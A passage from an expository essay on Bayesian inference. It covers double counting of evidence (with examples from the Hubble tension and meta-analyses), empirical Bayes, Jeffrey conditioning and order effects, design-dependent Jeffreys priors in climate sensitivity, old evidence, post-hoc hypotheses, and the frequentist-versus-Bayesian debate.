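Camarena and Marra (2023), in *The tension in the absolute magnitude of Type Ia supernovae*, compared the repaired prior with a full likelihood that includes those correlations. In the standard model, the prior gave an H₀ of 73.6 ± 1.1 and the full likelihood gave nearly the same. That agreement proves little, because they had built the prior by working backwards from 73.6 ± 1.1. The same prior also reproduced the full results, including the correlations between parameters, when they let w vary, which is more reassuring. Greene and Cyr-Racine likewise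 found only a small difference between a prior on M_B and their own full likelihood in the standard model.

The value of M_B depends on how a supernova catalogue's raw brightnesses are corrected, so the prior has to match the catalogue. Camarena and Marra's 2021 paper gives slightly different priors for three catalogues.

Researchers still make this mistake. Efstathiou (2026), in *Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension*, says that the literature contains many misleading analyses with a prior on H₀, and recommends always using M_B with supernova data. In terms of M_B, the tension is a disagreement about the brightness of supernovae. Cepheids give M_B = −19.204 ± 0.030, and the microwave background with the standard model gives −19.430 ± 0.013. The gap is about 7 standard deviations, and no theory about the recent expansion can close it by changing H₀ alone.

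### Sources that share an error

Losing evidence usually makes a posterior too wide or puts it in the wrong place. Counting evidence twice makes the posterior too narrow. The mildest form of double counting is treating two related sources as independent.

Take two estimates of the same quantity, each with variance 1. If their errors are independent, the variance of their average is 0.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is

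$$\frac{1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.5}{4} = 0.75$$

This correlation is common. It arises exactly when a trial compares two treatments with one shared control group and the three groups are the same size with equally variable results. If the control group does badly by chance, both treatments look better than they are. The average of n such estimates has variance 0.5 + 0.5/n, so a thousand of them are no better than two independent ones.

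The prior route handles this correctly if the analyst uses the right likelihood. After seeing the first estimate, y₁, the analyst should expect the second to share part of its error:

$$y_2 \mid \theta, y_1 \sim N\big(\theta + 0.5\,(y_1 - \theta),\ 0.75\big)$$

Updating on this gives a posterior variance of 0.75, because the second estimate contributes a third of the information an independent one would. The ordinary likelihood, with mean θ and variance 1, would wrongly give 0.5.

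Overlapping patients have the same effect. Suppose two registries each report a recovery rate among 40 patients, and 20 of those patients are in both. The correlation is again 0.5. An analyst who treats the reports as independent claims the precision of 80 patients, while one who allows for the correlation gets the precision of about 53. The registries contain 60 different people, but averaging the two reports gives the shared patients double weight, which loses some precision. An analyst with the patient records from both registries could count each person once and get the full precision of 60. *Double-counting of populations in evidence synthesis in public health* warns that this kind of overlap may become a significant problem as reviewers draw more on registries and electronic health records.

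Several of the methods astronomers use to measure distance are calibrated on one galaxy, NGC 4258, whose own distance is uncertain by about 1.5%. An error in that distance shifts the results of all these methods in the same direction, so averaging them doesn't remove it. Casertano, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Distance Network*, combined many such methods by splitting each published error into its sources and entering the shared parts as covariances, and obtained an H₀ of 73.50 ± 0.81. They left out combinations of telescopes whose shared errors nobody had worked out, which seems better than setting an unknown correlation to zero.

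### The same results entered twice

In the most extreme case of dependence, the two sources are identical. With the even prior, the new study's 27 recoveries in 40 patients give a posterior of Beta(28,14), with 95% of its probability between about 52% and 80%. Entering the same 40 patients again changes the posterior to Beta(55,27) and narrows that range to about 57% to 77%. The probability that fewer than half of patients would recover drops from 1.4% to about 0.1%, even though there are no new data. This is equivalent to using a discount factor of 2 in a power prior, where the maximum should be 1.

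Double counting is more likely to happen by accident, when a team takes its prior from a meta-analysis that already includes its new study. Suppose a reviewer has pooled both recovery studies and published the result as Beta(40,22). The new team, wanting to use all the outside evidence, adopts this as its prior and updates it on its own 40 patients. It gets Beta(67,35), a posterior for 100 patients when there were only 60. The range narrows from 52%–76% to 56%–75%, and the estimate moves towards the team's own result.

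Taking the study out of the meta-analysis first avoids counting it twice. For counts, subtracting 27 recoveries and 13 failures from Beta(40,22) leaves Beta(13,9), the prior the team should have used. For plain pooling of normal estimates, the analyst subtracts the new study's precision (one over its variance) from the pooled precision. In a hierarchical model, the new study has also influenced the estimated heterogeneity, so refitting the model without that study is safer.

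Double counting spreads easily because summaries draw on other summaries. In *Overstating the evidence*, Senn (2009) found examples of double counting in meta-analyses in leading medical journals, and considered it a more serious problem than missing studies, which had received far more attention. Several published posteriors can also include the same prior, which affects what a study should report.

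The prior on H₀ also counted some data twice. Camarena and Marra counted 175 supernovae that had been used to produce the SH0ES figure and were also in the catalogue they were fitting. In a later catalogue, 277 measurements overlapped. The double counting seems to have had little effect, since the two priors gave almost the same H₀ with a constant w (69.6 against 69.4). Most of the error came from losing the information about brightness.

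Evidence is reused more subtly when people judge a theory by its agreement with data already used to fit it. *In the Realm of the Hubble tension* (2021), a review of proposed solutions, describes a late change in dark energy but cautions that the result already includes a prior on H₀ from SH0ES. A reader who took the result's closeness to the SH0ES figure as fresh support would count that figure twice.

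### When the data supply their own prior

Empirical Bayes appears to double count by design, because the analyst estimates the prior from the same data that will then update it.

Suppose 50 hospitals each report a result for the treatment, with a standard error of 1. The analyst estimates the mean and spread of the hospitals' true values, then uses a normal distribution with that mean and spread as the prior for each hospital. Hospital 7's result is then counted twice, first in setting the prior and again as hospital 7's data.

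Let the true values have a standard deviation of 1, and suppose for now that the analyst knows this. Each hospital's estimate then lies halfway between its own result and the overall average, with a reported variance of 0.5. A full hierarchical analysis, which gives the unknown average a flat prior of its own, produces exactly the same estimates. It differs only in the variance, which with n hospitals is

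$$0.5 + \frac{0.5}{n}$$

With 50 hospitals the correct variance is 0.51, so the shortcut's reported value of 0.5 is harmless. With two hospitals the correct variance is 0.75, and reporting 0.5 seriously understates the uncertainty. With one hospital it is 1. The "prior" is then centred on that hospital's own result, so updating it with that result counts the result twice.

The main defence of empirical Bayes is that using the data to learn about the prior is legitimate, since a hierarchical model does that too. Its fault is that it treats the estimated average as known, which matters less as the number of hospitals grows. Empirical Bayes also has a frequentist defence. For four or more normal measurements of equal precision, suitable estimators that pull each result towards the average have a smaller expected total squared error than the raw results, whatever the true values are. That guarantee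 covers the hospitals as a group, so a hospital that really is exceptional may still get a worse estimate.

The defence is weaker when the spread is also unknown and there are few hospitals. With two hospitals in this example, a standard estimate of the spread comes out at zero 52% of the time by chance, and the analyst would then pool the hospitals as if they were identical. With 50 hospitals, this would happen about 0.1% of the time. An analyst with only a handful of units should put priors on both the average and the spread and fit everything together, which uses each result once. Forming a hypothesis after seeing the data is a related problem, but it belongs with the question of the order of events.

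### How to find the mistakes

To look for lost evidence, the analyst can start by listing every unknown in the new study's likelihood and checking which ones the outside evidence bears on. If any of those are missing from the prior, evidence may have been lost. In the supernova analyses, the list would have included M_B.

Efstathiou proposes a more direct test that uses two copies of the suspect parameter. The outside evidence informs one copy and the remaining data inform the other, and the analyst merges them only if their posteriors overlap substantially. Benevento and colleagues did something close to this. Without the Cepheid calibration, they found M_B = −19.415 ± 0.013 from their other data, even when they allowed a late change in dark energy. SH0ES had implied −19.22 ± 0.042. The two values differ by 4.4 standard deviations, so the late change had not solved the problem, even though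 its H₀ looked good. If the outside data are available, an even stronger test is to fit everything jointly at least once and compare the posterior with the one obtained from the summary.

The simplest check for double counting is to compare the number of patients a distribution represents with the number studied. Beta(55,27) represents 80 patients beyond the even prior, but the study had only 40, so each was counted twice. For reviews of reviews, an index called the corrected covered area measures overlap. It is the number of times studies reappear in further reviews, divided by the number of times they could have reappeared. *Exercise-based interventions for sarcopenic obesity in middle-aged and older adults*, a review of meta-analyses on exercise for people with both low muscle and excess fat, found an index of 0.238 and classed the overlap as very high. It did not pool the meta-analyses,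 because that would have counted the same trials repeatedly and given misleading precision.

Leaving out one source at a time helps find a source with too much influence, but it is poor at finding duplicates. If someone has entered the 40 patients twice, removing one copy moves the mean only from 67.1% to 66.7%, which makes the result look robust. Casertano and colleagues point out that their own leave-one-out results share most of their data and so should differ by much less than their stated errors. They also split the evidence into separate paths to H₀ that share no calibrators or intermediate steps. Agreement between those paths is much better evidence than agreement between overlapping ones.

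Finally, the analyst can simulate the whole procedure, including the construction of the prior, and count how often the 95% intervals contain the true value. For normal measurements, entering the same data twice lowers coverage to 83%, and treating two estimates with a correlation of 0.5 as independent lowers it to 89%. But the simulation can reveal double counting only if it includes the overlap. An analyst who doesn't know that 20 patients are in both registries will simulate two separate groups and find nothing wrong, so somebody still has to compare the patient lists. Senn's proposal that meta-analyses be transparent and checkable would partly mean having such lists.

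## When does the order of the evidence start to matter?

Harold Jeffreys's remark that the order of the data does not matter holds for an analyst who is certain of the evidence, keeps to one starting prior and lists every hypothesis in advance. Investigators often don't meet these conditions. A record may be hard to read, or a formula based on the experiment's design may determine the prior. The evidence may be so familiar that nobody can say what they would believe without it, and someone may think of the best hypothesis only after the data have been collected.

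### Evidence that nobody is sure of

Suppose the earlier study's paper record is smudged, so the number of recoveries among the 20 patients could be 12 or 17. The even starting prior makes all counts equally probable, so the team first gives each reading a probability of 50%. Someone then holds the page under a lamp and becomes 80% sure that the number is 12. The team still isn't certain of either reading, so it can't condition on 12.

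The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose name is easy to confuse with that of Jeffreys, proposed a rule for such cases in the 1960s. Let E be "the count was 12". Jeffrey's rule resets the probability of E to its new value and leaves alone all probabilities conditional on E or on its being false:

$$P_{new}(A) = P_{new}(E)\; P(A \mid E) + P_{new}(\text{not } E)\; P(A \mid \text{not } E)$$

If 12 of the 20 patients recovered, the next patient has a 59% chance of recovering, and if 17 did, the chance is 82%. When the new probability of E is 80%, the rule gives a weighted average of these two chances, which is 64%. When the new probability of E is 100%, the rule is the same as ordinary conditioning.

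Suppose a nurse from the earlier team half remembers the number 12. Her memory alone would raise the probability of E from 50% to 60%. If the team records each clue as the probability it would produce alone, applying the rule to the lamp and then the nurse moves the probability to 80% and then to 60%. In the reverse order, it moves to 60% and then to 80%. The final probability depends only on the last clue, even though both clues favour 12.

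The team can instead record each clue as a likelihood ratio. Starting from even odds, a clue that moves the probability of E to 0.8 has a ratio of 4, and one that moves it to 0.6 has a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 6 to 1, so E has a probability of 0.857 whichever clue comes first.

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the overwriting is a defect in Jeffrey's rule. Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, attributes the complaint to a "profoundly mistaken" assumption that learning the same thing must always lead to the same new probability. Raising the probability of E from 50% to 60% multiplies its odds by 1.5, which is evidence for E, while lowering it from 80% to 60% multiplies them by 0.375, which is evidence against E. Resetting E to 0.6 therefore represents different evidence depending on the starting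 probability. Wagner reports that Rudolf Carnap had told Jeffrey in letters in the late 1950s that the new probability reflects the old evidence as well as the new.

Hartry Field (1978) rewrote Jeffrey's rule in terms of the ratio of new odds to old, and if those ratios are held fixed, the order no longer matters. Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, built on this and concluded that the worry about order was unjustified. The choice of ratio matters because the ratio of new to old probabilities, which Jeffrey tried first, can't always be applied to a different starting probability. For example, a clue that doubles a probability of 40% cannot double one of 60%. In Jeffrey's own example, applying the ratios in the opposite order produced probabilities that added up to 441/437 instead of 1. According to Wagner, Jeffrey later found the remedy but never discussed it in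 print.

Field had interpreted his ratio as the direct effect of a sensory stimulus, and Daniel Garber (1980) objected that repeating the stimulus would then drive belief towards certainty. If each look at the smudge multiplied the odds of E by 1.5, ten looks would raise its probability from 50% to 98%. Wagner keeps Field's mathematics but interprets the ratio as a measure of what the team learns, not of the stimulus's effect. As can happen with studies, repeated looks at the same smudge are not conditionally independent, so the team learns almost nothing from the tenth look and its ratio is close to 1.

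Jeffrey's rule also has defenders who accept that it depends on order. Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, argued that reversing the numbers does not reverse the experiences behind them. A team that goes from 0.8 to 0.6 has seen something that counts against 12, while a team that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has not, so the two may reasonably reach different final probabilities. Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, replies that this defence only moves the defect into the rule's inputs. Her complaint has some force, because a count of 12 in 20 means the same thing wherever it comes in a sequence, but what an instruction to set E to 0.6 means depends on what E was before.

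Jonathan Weisberg (2009) argued that likelihood ratios have a drawback too. Suppose the team learns that the lamp makes 7s look like 2s. The look under the lamp should now count for less, because how strongly an experience supports a belief depends on one's other beliefs. Philosophers call this view holism. If the look has a fixed ratio of 4, the order doesn't matter, but the news about the lamp can't weaken it. If the ratio depends on what the team believes at the time, the order can matter again. Weisberg concluded that neither Jeffrey's rule nor ordinary conditioning can both respect holism and keep the order from mattering.

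The team can often avoid the choice by including the lamp's condition in the model. The team then treats "the digit looked like a 2" as data, with a likelihood that depends on both the true digit and the lamp's condition. News about the lamp becomes ordinary evidence that can arrive before or after the team looks at the digit. But this works only if the team has already thought of faulty lamps, or rebuilds the model when it thinks of them.

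Multiplying ratios is also wrong when two probabilities are rival verdicts on the same evidence. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) points out that a joint model would give two incompatible verdicts zero probability of both holding, which may mean that the model is wrong, and suggests mixing them instead. An equal mixture of 0.8 and 0.6 is 0.7. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) compares averaging and multiplying for medical tests. Take the test from the introduction, which is positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, where 20% of patients are sick. For two positives and a negative, multiplying the likelihoods gives a 24% probability of sickness, and averaging the three separate posteriors gives 30%. The 24% is right for three independent tests on one patient. The 30% is right for a single test if the doctor, having misplaced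 the result, is two-thirds sure that it was positive. (For other people's opinions, Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, identify the one standard pooling rule that keeps order irrelevant under Jeffrey's rule.)

### Default priors that depend on the design

Order can also matter when every count is certain, if a formula supplies the prior. Jeffreys proposed such a formula for analysts who have no outside evidence or want to leave it out. His default prior is proportional to the square root of the expected Fisher information, h(θ), which measures how sharply the experiment's data would pin down the parameter on average if its true value were θ:

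$$\pi(\theta) \propto \sqrt{h(\theta)}$$

One attraction of this prior is that, unlike a flat prior, it gives the same answer whether the analyst works with the recovery rate or the odds of recovery. But it depends on the experiment's design, because the design affects how much information the experiment can be expected to provide.

So far it has not mattered how the recovery studies decided when to stop. Suppose the earlier one set out to treat exactly 20 patients, while the new one treated patients until the 27th recovery, which happened to be the 40th patient. For a fixed number of patients, Jeffreys's formula gives

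$$\pi(\theta) \propto \theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$$

which is Beta(0.5,0.5). For a study that stops at a fixed number of recoveries, it gives

$$\pi(\theta) \propto \theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$$

which is Beta(0,0.5), a curve with infinite area. An analyst who starts with the earlier study uses its default prior, adds all 39 recoveries and 21 failures, and ends with Beta(39.5,21.5). One who starts with the new study ends with Beta(39,21.5).

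This does not contradict the theorem, which requires a single starting prior. The formula gave two different priors, depending on which study the analyst started with.

A difference of half a recovery hardly matters among 60 patients: the posterior means are 64.8% and 64.5%. It matters more for rare outcomes. If 2 of 40 patients suffer a side effect, the default estimate of its rate is 6.1% if the researchers planned to enroll 40 patients and 4.9% if they planned to stop at the second case. The two likelihoods differ only by a constant factor, so getting different estimates violates the likelihood principle.

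Lewis (2013), in *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships*, accepts that consequence. He treats a default prior as a weighting rather than a belief about θ, chosen so that the resulting intervals contain the true value about as often as they should over many repetitions. A study that runs until a fixed number of side effects have occurred will enrol more patients if side effects are rare, so it is expected to provide more information about low rates than a study of fixed size, and the weighting accounts for this.

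His clearest example is a sphere whose radius θ someone estimates by measuring its circumference, and then again by measuring its volume. Both measurements have normal errors. The default prior is flat for the circumference and proportional to θ² for the volume, so the two orders give posteriors that differ by a factor of θ². Lewis simulated many such pairs of measurements and counted how often the true radius fell in each 5% tail of the posterior:

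| Prior | True value in the lower 5% tail | True value in the upper 5% tail |
|---|---|---|
| Flat (circumference first) | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| θ² (volume first) | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| Computed from both designs | 5.7% | 5.6% |

The last row is his remedy. Fisher information from independent experiments adds, while likelihoods multiply. Lewis keeps a running total of the information and a running product of the likelihoods, and computes the prior once, from the total:

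$$p(\theta \mid x_A, x_B) \propto L_A(\theta)\, L_B(\theta)\, \sqrt{h_A(\theta) + h_B(\theta)}$$

Changing the order of a sum or product doesn't change the result, so the posterior doesn't depend on the order of the evidence. For the recovery studies, the posterior mean is about 64.6%, between the other two means.

Under this remedy, an analyst can still condition on all the data together, using the prior for the combined design. But the earlier study's posterior can no longer serve as the prior for the new study, because it already includes the earlier design's default prior. Lewis applies the same reasoning to real outside knowledge, which he would enter as a notional observation with its own Fisher information. This is awkward when the knowledge is an expert's hunch, because Fisher information is an average over the results an experiment could have produced. A hunch doesn't come from an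 experiment, so the analyst would have to make one up.

Lewis developed these ideas while studying climate sensitivity, the long-run warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The temperature record alone is weak evidence against high values because nobody knows exactly how much warming air pollution has masked, so the prior has a large influence. Lewis (2025), in *Comment on "Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"*, discusses a 2020 assessment led by Steven Sherwood. With a flat prior from 0 to 20°C, the assessment's historical evidence produced a median of 8.5°C and a 95% upper bound of 18.6°C. That bound existed only because the prior stopped at 20°C. With Lewis's default prior and a correction to the likelihood, the median was 4.2°C and the upper bound was 13.7°C.

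He concludes more generally that scientific uncertainty ranges should be calibrated, and that priors expressing a researcher's beliefs don't guarantee this. Even a prior that gives calibrated ranges for one line of evidence may stop doing so after ordinary updating on another.

In the article that Lewis was answering, Sherwood and Chris Forest (2024) had argued that probability is most useful for expressing what someone expects, rather than as a "quasi-objective calculation" from chosen models and data. In *Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity* (2015), the statistician Andrew Gelman responded to a reader's question about Lewis's prior. The reader complained that this prior peaks at zero, which is physically implausible for climate sensitivity, and suspected that it pulled Lewis's estimates down. Gelman saw no reason to think the Jeffreys prior a good idea in any particular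 example, and described a prior as a model, just as a data distribution is.

For Lewis's later work, that suspicion is mostly wrong. The 2020 assessment's main estimate, which combined several kinds of evidence and used a different flat prior, was 3.1°C. Changing to the default prior and correcting the likelihoods raised it to 3.23°C. The drop to Lewis's final figure of 2.16°C came from revising the physical inputs, so most of his dispute with Sherwood is not about priors.

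The two sides disagree about order because they want different things from a prior. The plausible sizes of a sphere are the same whether someone plans to measure it with a tape measure or a tank of water, so a prior that expresses beliefs about the sphere shouldn't change with the instrument. An analyst who keeps one such prior will get the same posterior whatever the order of the evidence, but that posterior isn't guaranteed to be calibrated. Lewis's simulations show that the loss of calibration can be substantial when the data are weak. They don't show that Bayes's rule is at fault, since the rule doesn't guarantee that a weighting chosen for one experiment will suit another.

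### Evidence that everyone already knew

A doctor who read about the 20 earlier patients years ago can't use her present opinion as the prior for analysing them, because those patients have already shaped it. Lewis makes the same complaint about climate scientists, whose expectations come largely from the observations they are about to analyse. To avoid counting the evidence twice, they would have to start from the opinion they would hold without it, and it is unclear what that opinion is.

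Clark Glymour (1980) turned this into a general objection to Bayesian accounts of science, now called the problem of old evidence. His best-known example is the orbit of Mercury. Its closest point to the Sun shifts a little more each century than Newton's theory could explain, and astronomers had known this since the 1850s. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the extra shift, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But if everyone was already certain of the evidence E, then P(E) was 1, and so was P(E | H) for any hypothesis H with some probability. Bayes's rule gives

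$$P(H \mid E) = P(H) \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E)} = P(H) \times \frac{1}{1} = P(H)$$

On this calculation Mercury's orbit could not support general relativity at all.

Colin Howson's answer was to use the probabilities a person would have if they did not know E. Before anyone knew about the extra shift, P(E) would have been well below 1, so learning of the shift would have raised the probability of the theory that predicted it. Statisticians do this without noticing. The probability of 12 recoveries in 20 patients at a 60% recovery rate is still 0.18 after the team has counted the recoveries, because it is calculated from the model, not from anyone's current beliefs.

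Christopher Meacham (2016) examined a more systematic version that uses an ur-prior, a hypothetical set of probabilities that contains none of the person's evidence. At any moment, the person's probabilities should equal the ur-prior conditioned on all the evidence they have. Only the total evidence matters, so the order in which it arrived makes no difference. The doctor's opinion should be the same whether she read about the earlier patients before or after the new ones.

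The hypothetical prior is hard to specify. Asking what someone would really have believed without the evidence can give absurd answers. Without the earlier trial, for example, the doctor might never have heard of the drug. Deleting the evidence from her beliefs is no simpler. If she forgets that 12 of the 20 patients recovered but still knows that 8 did not, she can still work out the result. She has to remove everything that would let her do so, including her memory of colleagues' reactions to the result, and there may be several ways to do that.

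Another option is to treat the ur-prior as a statement of how the person weighs evidence, without claiming that anyone ever held it. That avoids the odd counterfactuals but leaves the numbers hard to check. A statistician can often use a prior that reflects some experience. The doctor's only has to leave out the 20 patients, and if her opinion were Beta(13,9), she could subtract them. For most opinions, though, nobody knows how much to subtract. An even starting prior, or one based on other drugs for the same illness, is then a more honest choice than trying to remember what she used to think.

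### Hypotheses thought of after the data

Nobody had thought of general relativity when astronomers measured the shift in Mercury's orbit, so nobody had given the theory a prior. Conditioning can't introduce a new theory later, so the analyst has to add it to the list of hypotheses, assign a new starting prior and condition on all the evidence again. A team can do this if it kept the earlier patients' records, but may be unable to if it kept only a posterior over the old hypotheses.

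The blogger dynomight, in *Good if make prior after data instead of before*, argues that this happens all the time outside textbooks. The example is whether aliens are visiting Earth, with a prior of 50%. The evidence includes grainy videos and pilots' reports of objects making impossible manoeuvres, but no clear photographs or debris. The reports seem improbable if there are no aliens, and the lack of better evidence seems improbable if there are. If these cancel out, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of aliens stays at 50%, which dynomight finds insane.

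Now split each hypothesis in two:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Fits the evidence? | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aliens, and people don't imagine evidence of them | 41% | No | 0% |
| No aliens, but people do imagine such evidence | 9% | Yes | 90% |
| Aliens who leave obvious traces | 49% | No | 0% |
| Aliens who only ever allow grainy videos | 1% | Yes | 10% |

The prior for aliens is still 50%, but the posterior is now 10%. The evidence rules out two rows and fits the other two equally well, which leaves odds of 9 to 1 against aliens.

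The two calculations used different likelihoods. The likelihood of a broad hypothesis is a weighted average over its more specific versions, like that of the uniform model earlier. Only 1 part in 50 of the alien hypothesis fits the evidence, compared with 9 parts in 50 of the alternative, so the likelihood ratio should have been 9 to 1 against aliens. The first calculation mistakenly treated it as even. As dynomight acknowledges, correcting that ratio would fix the first calculation, but working out the correct ratio requires the finer breakdown.

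Before seeing the videos, few people would have thought to ask how much aliens enjoy teasing us. So dynomight recommends looking at the data to find out which distinctions matter, then asking how probable each category would have seemed without the data. This applies Howson's hypothetical prior to hypotheses that people formulated only after seeing the data.

One commenter on the post objects that a prior built this way is incoherent. If the prior depends on the data, the analyst is no longer following the laws of probability and loses the guarantees they provide, such as protection against sets of bets that are certain to lose money. The commenter also sees double counting, because the analyst uses the data to choose one model from all those that might have been built, gives it a probability of 1, and then tests it on the same data. In the commenter's view, such methods look good in thought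 experiments, where the writer already knows the sensible answer, but they also reinforce wrong answers when the data are misleading. Dynomight denies recommending double counting, says the post was meant as a non-technical explanation of existing ideas, and asks which passages suggested otherwise. The commenter answers that building a model after seeing the data, while pretending not to have seen them, favours that model more than a fully coherent method would.

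The recovery data give an example of when the charge is fair. Suppose someone sees 27 recoveries in 40 patients and then proposes that the recovery rate is exactly 67.5%. This hypothesis makes the result 5.5 times more probable than the uniform model does, so at even prior odds its posterior probability would be 85%. But whatever the count had been, a rate chosen to match it would have made the result at least 5 times more probable than the uniform model does.

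Without the data, there was no reason to prefer 67.5% to the 40 other rates that match a possible count. If the prior given to the late hypothesis is divided equally among all 41 rates, their average likelihood is almost the same as the uniform model's, and the advantage disappears. The late hypothesis can still be included, but with about one forty-first of the prior that its inventor gave it. An analyst who follows dynomight's advice strictly would make that adjustment and would not count any evidence twice.

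The aliens example is harder because nobody can count the alternatives. Once the evidence has ruled out two rows, the posterior depends only on the ratio between 9% and 1%. Changing the 9% to 3% raises the probability of aliens to 25%. Someone chose those figures after seeing the videos and already thinking that 50% was too high, so we can't tell whether that person would have chosen the same figures beforehand.

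Working through imaginary results first is a partial safeguard. In a method that another commenter attributes to the statistician Leonard Savage, one writes down what one would conclude from each possible body of evidence, then adjusts those conclusions until they are consistent with each other and with a single prior. This could have exposed the faulty likelihood for aliens, if anyone had thought to imagine a world full of grainy videos. Where there is no plausible hypothesis at all, the calculation may have to wait. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* compares this to a murder mystery, in which a detective needs some idea of how the killing could have happened before a clue can count for or against a suspect.

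The first commenter's main proposal is to split the data, exploring one part freely and keeping the rest for the final analysis. This works well for the recovery study, where the team could look for patterns in 20 patients and test them on the other 20, whose results could not have influenced the choice of hypothesis. The final test would then use only half the sample, which is a serious drawback with 40 patients but a negligible one with 40,000.

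It would help much less with the aliens. Half of the videos might suggest the four categories, but the other half would be about as probable with teasing aliens as with imaginative humans, so the odds between those two would stay where the analyst had set them. Changing those odds takes a different kind of evidence, which a commenter who has used military targeting cameras supplies for one of the famous videos. The object was 3.4 miles from the camera and the background about 11 miles away, so a balloon drifting in the wind would have seemed to race across the screen.

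## Why do frequentist studies report a result and leave readers to combine it?

Most of the disputes about order were about the starting prior, which a frequentist study doesn't need. The new team publishes its own result of 27 recoveries in 40 patients, and readers who also want to use the 20 earlier patients have to add them themselves.

### The case for leaving it to readers

Readers of a trial report start from different beliefs. The company that makes the drug, a doctor who has watched similar drugs fail and a patient who has tried everything else would probably choose different priors. A posterior computed from the company's prior is not much use to the doctor. An estimate with its standard error is useful to all of them, because each can combine it with their own prior.

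A study's own result is also easier to check. Anyone with the records can recount the 27 recoveries, but checking a posterior that includes outside evidence also requires finding out why the team used some studies and not others. Chiam, König and Posch (2025), in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials using External Controls*, show how that choice can bias the result. Suppose three past trials recorded response rates of 15%, 20% and 25% in their control groups. A team borrowing these patients drops the 25% trial, perhaps because it is old or defined response a little differently. The average control rate falls from 20% to 17.5%, which makes the new treatment look better. Each exclusion can sound reasonable, and a team that already knows the results may not notice its own motive. Readers who combine studies can make the same mistake, but others can still use the new study's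 own result.

Frequentist studies also leave out outside evidence to keep their error guarantees. The type I error rate is how often a procedure declares an effect when there is none. Drug regulators usually limit it to 2.5%, so no more than about one in 40 useless drugs should pass any given trial, however confident their makers were. If the makers' confidence went into the prior, that limit would no longer hold. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) explains that an optimistic prior raises both the chance of detecting a real effect and the chance of declaring a false one, while a pessimistic prior lowers both.

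### Feelings, data and hidden judgements

In March 2025 the statisticians Norm Matloff and Frank Harrell argued on the social network X about priors, in a thread that Matloff (2025) later pieced together in *Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis*. Matloff objected to using feelings in medical research because it is a public good and one doctor's feelings differ from another's, though he didn't mind people using them to analyse the stock market for themselves. He also argued that researchers can use data to check an assumption such as "this measurement roughly follows a normal curve", but not a feeling.

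Bayesians often answer that an analyst can try several priors. Matloff replied that if the priors all give about the same result, the analyst is basically back to frequentist statistics, and if they don't, nobody can say which is correct. Another participant thought it was healthy for experts to disagree and for readers to see the range of answers. Matloff agreed that presenting several experts' opinions would be good, but said medical papers don't do this.

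Harrell calls the objectivity of frequentist methods an old illusion. He says researchers cannot in practice verify that data follow a normal curve, because this takes a surprisingly large sample. *My Journey from Frequentist to Bayesian Statistics* (Harrell, 2017) lists other judgements that frequentists make without calling them priors: when to stop a study, whether to test for effects in one direction or both, and how heavily to penalise multiple comparisons. Harrell recalls a trial that compared a low and a high dose of a drug with placebo. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. Because the trial made two comparisons, its investigators required a p-value below 0.03 for each, instead of the usual 0.05. The high dose had a p-value of 0.04, and the trial was recorded as completely negative.

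The recovery study has a similar problem. Suppose the team tests whether the recovery rate is above 50%. If it planned to treat 40 patients, the p-value for 27 recoveries is 1.9%. If it planned to continue until 13 patients had failed to recover, and the 13th failure happened to be the 40th patient, the p-value is 1.2%. The p-values differ even though the patients and their outcomes are identical. An analyst who uses the same prior under both plans gets the same posterior.

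Frequentist studies also use outside knowledge in their design. Ji calls it a misconception that frequentist practice is "prior-free", since working out how many patients to recruit requires guessing the size of the effect and how much the outcomes will vary. Those guesses come from earlier studies or clinical judgement. Readers use more outside knowledge when they interpret the result. For example, most would need a much smaller p-value to believe that a homeopathic remedy works than to believe that a new antibiotic does.

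These replies show that both sides use judgement, but it matters where they use it. If a team guesses the effect size badly, its study will be too small or too large, but the estimate will still be centred on what happened to the patients. A bad prior moves the estimate itself, so Matloff has a strong point here.

His argument about outside evidence is weaker. In the thread he accepts that previous data can justify a prior, and says that the analysis then becomes frequentist. By that standard, the Beta(13,9) prior based on the 20 earlier patients is acceptable, except for the uniform prior it started from. So his disagreement with Harrell is mainly about expert opinion. He doesn't settle whether the earlier patients resemble the new ones, which is partly a matter of opinion even when every record is accurate.

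Someone eventually has to form an opinion. Arman Oganisian, another participant in the thread, asked what a statistician should tell a doctor who wants to know the probability that a particular patient will relapse within a year. Matloff would give the percentage of similar patients who relapse and add that unknown factors could make this patient very different. Oganisian accepted this as a valid frequentist answer but thought it answered a different question.

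### A meta-analysis with one step missing

A frequentist can still combine studies, and the usual calculation turns out to be nearly a full Bayesian analysis. Suppose one trial estimates a drug's effect at 0.40 with a standard error of 0.20, and another estimates it at 0.10 with a standard error of 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no effect. An inverse-variance meta-analysis weights each estimate by one over its squared standard error, which gives weights of 25 and 100:

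$$\frac{25 \times 0.40 + 100 \times 0.10}{25 + 100} = 0.16 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{25 + 100}} = 0.089$$

The combined estimate is 0.16, with a standard error of 0.089. A Bayesian who starts from a flat prior multiplies the two likelihoods:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{both trials}) \propto e^{-25(\theta - 0.40)^2/2} \times e^{-100(\theta - 0.10)^2/2} \propto e^{-125(\theta - 0.16)^2/2}$$

The right-hand side is a normal curve with mean 0.16 and standard deviation 0.089, the same figures as in the meta-analysis. Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs"*, describe the same updating in two stages, where the earlier result becomes the prior for the later one.

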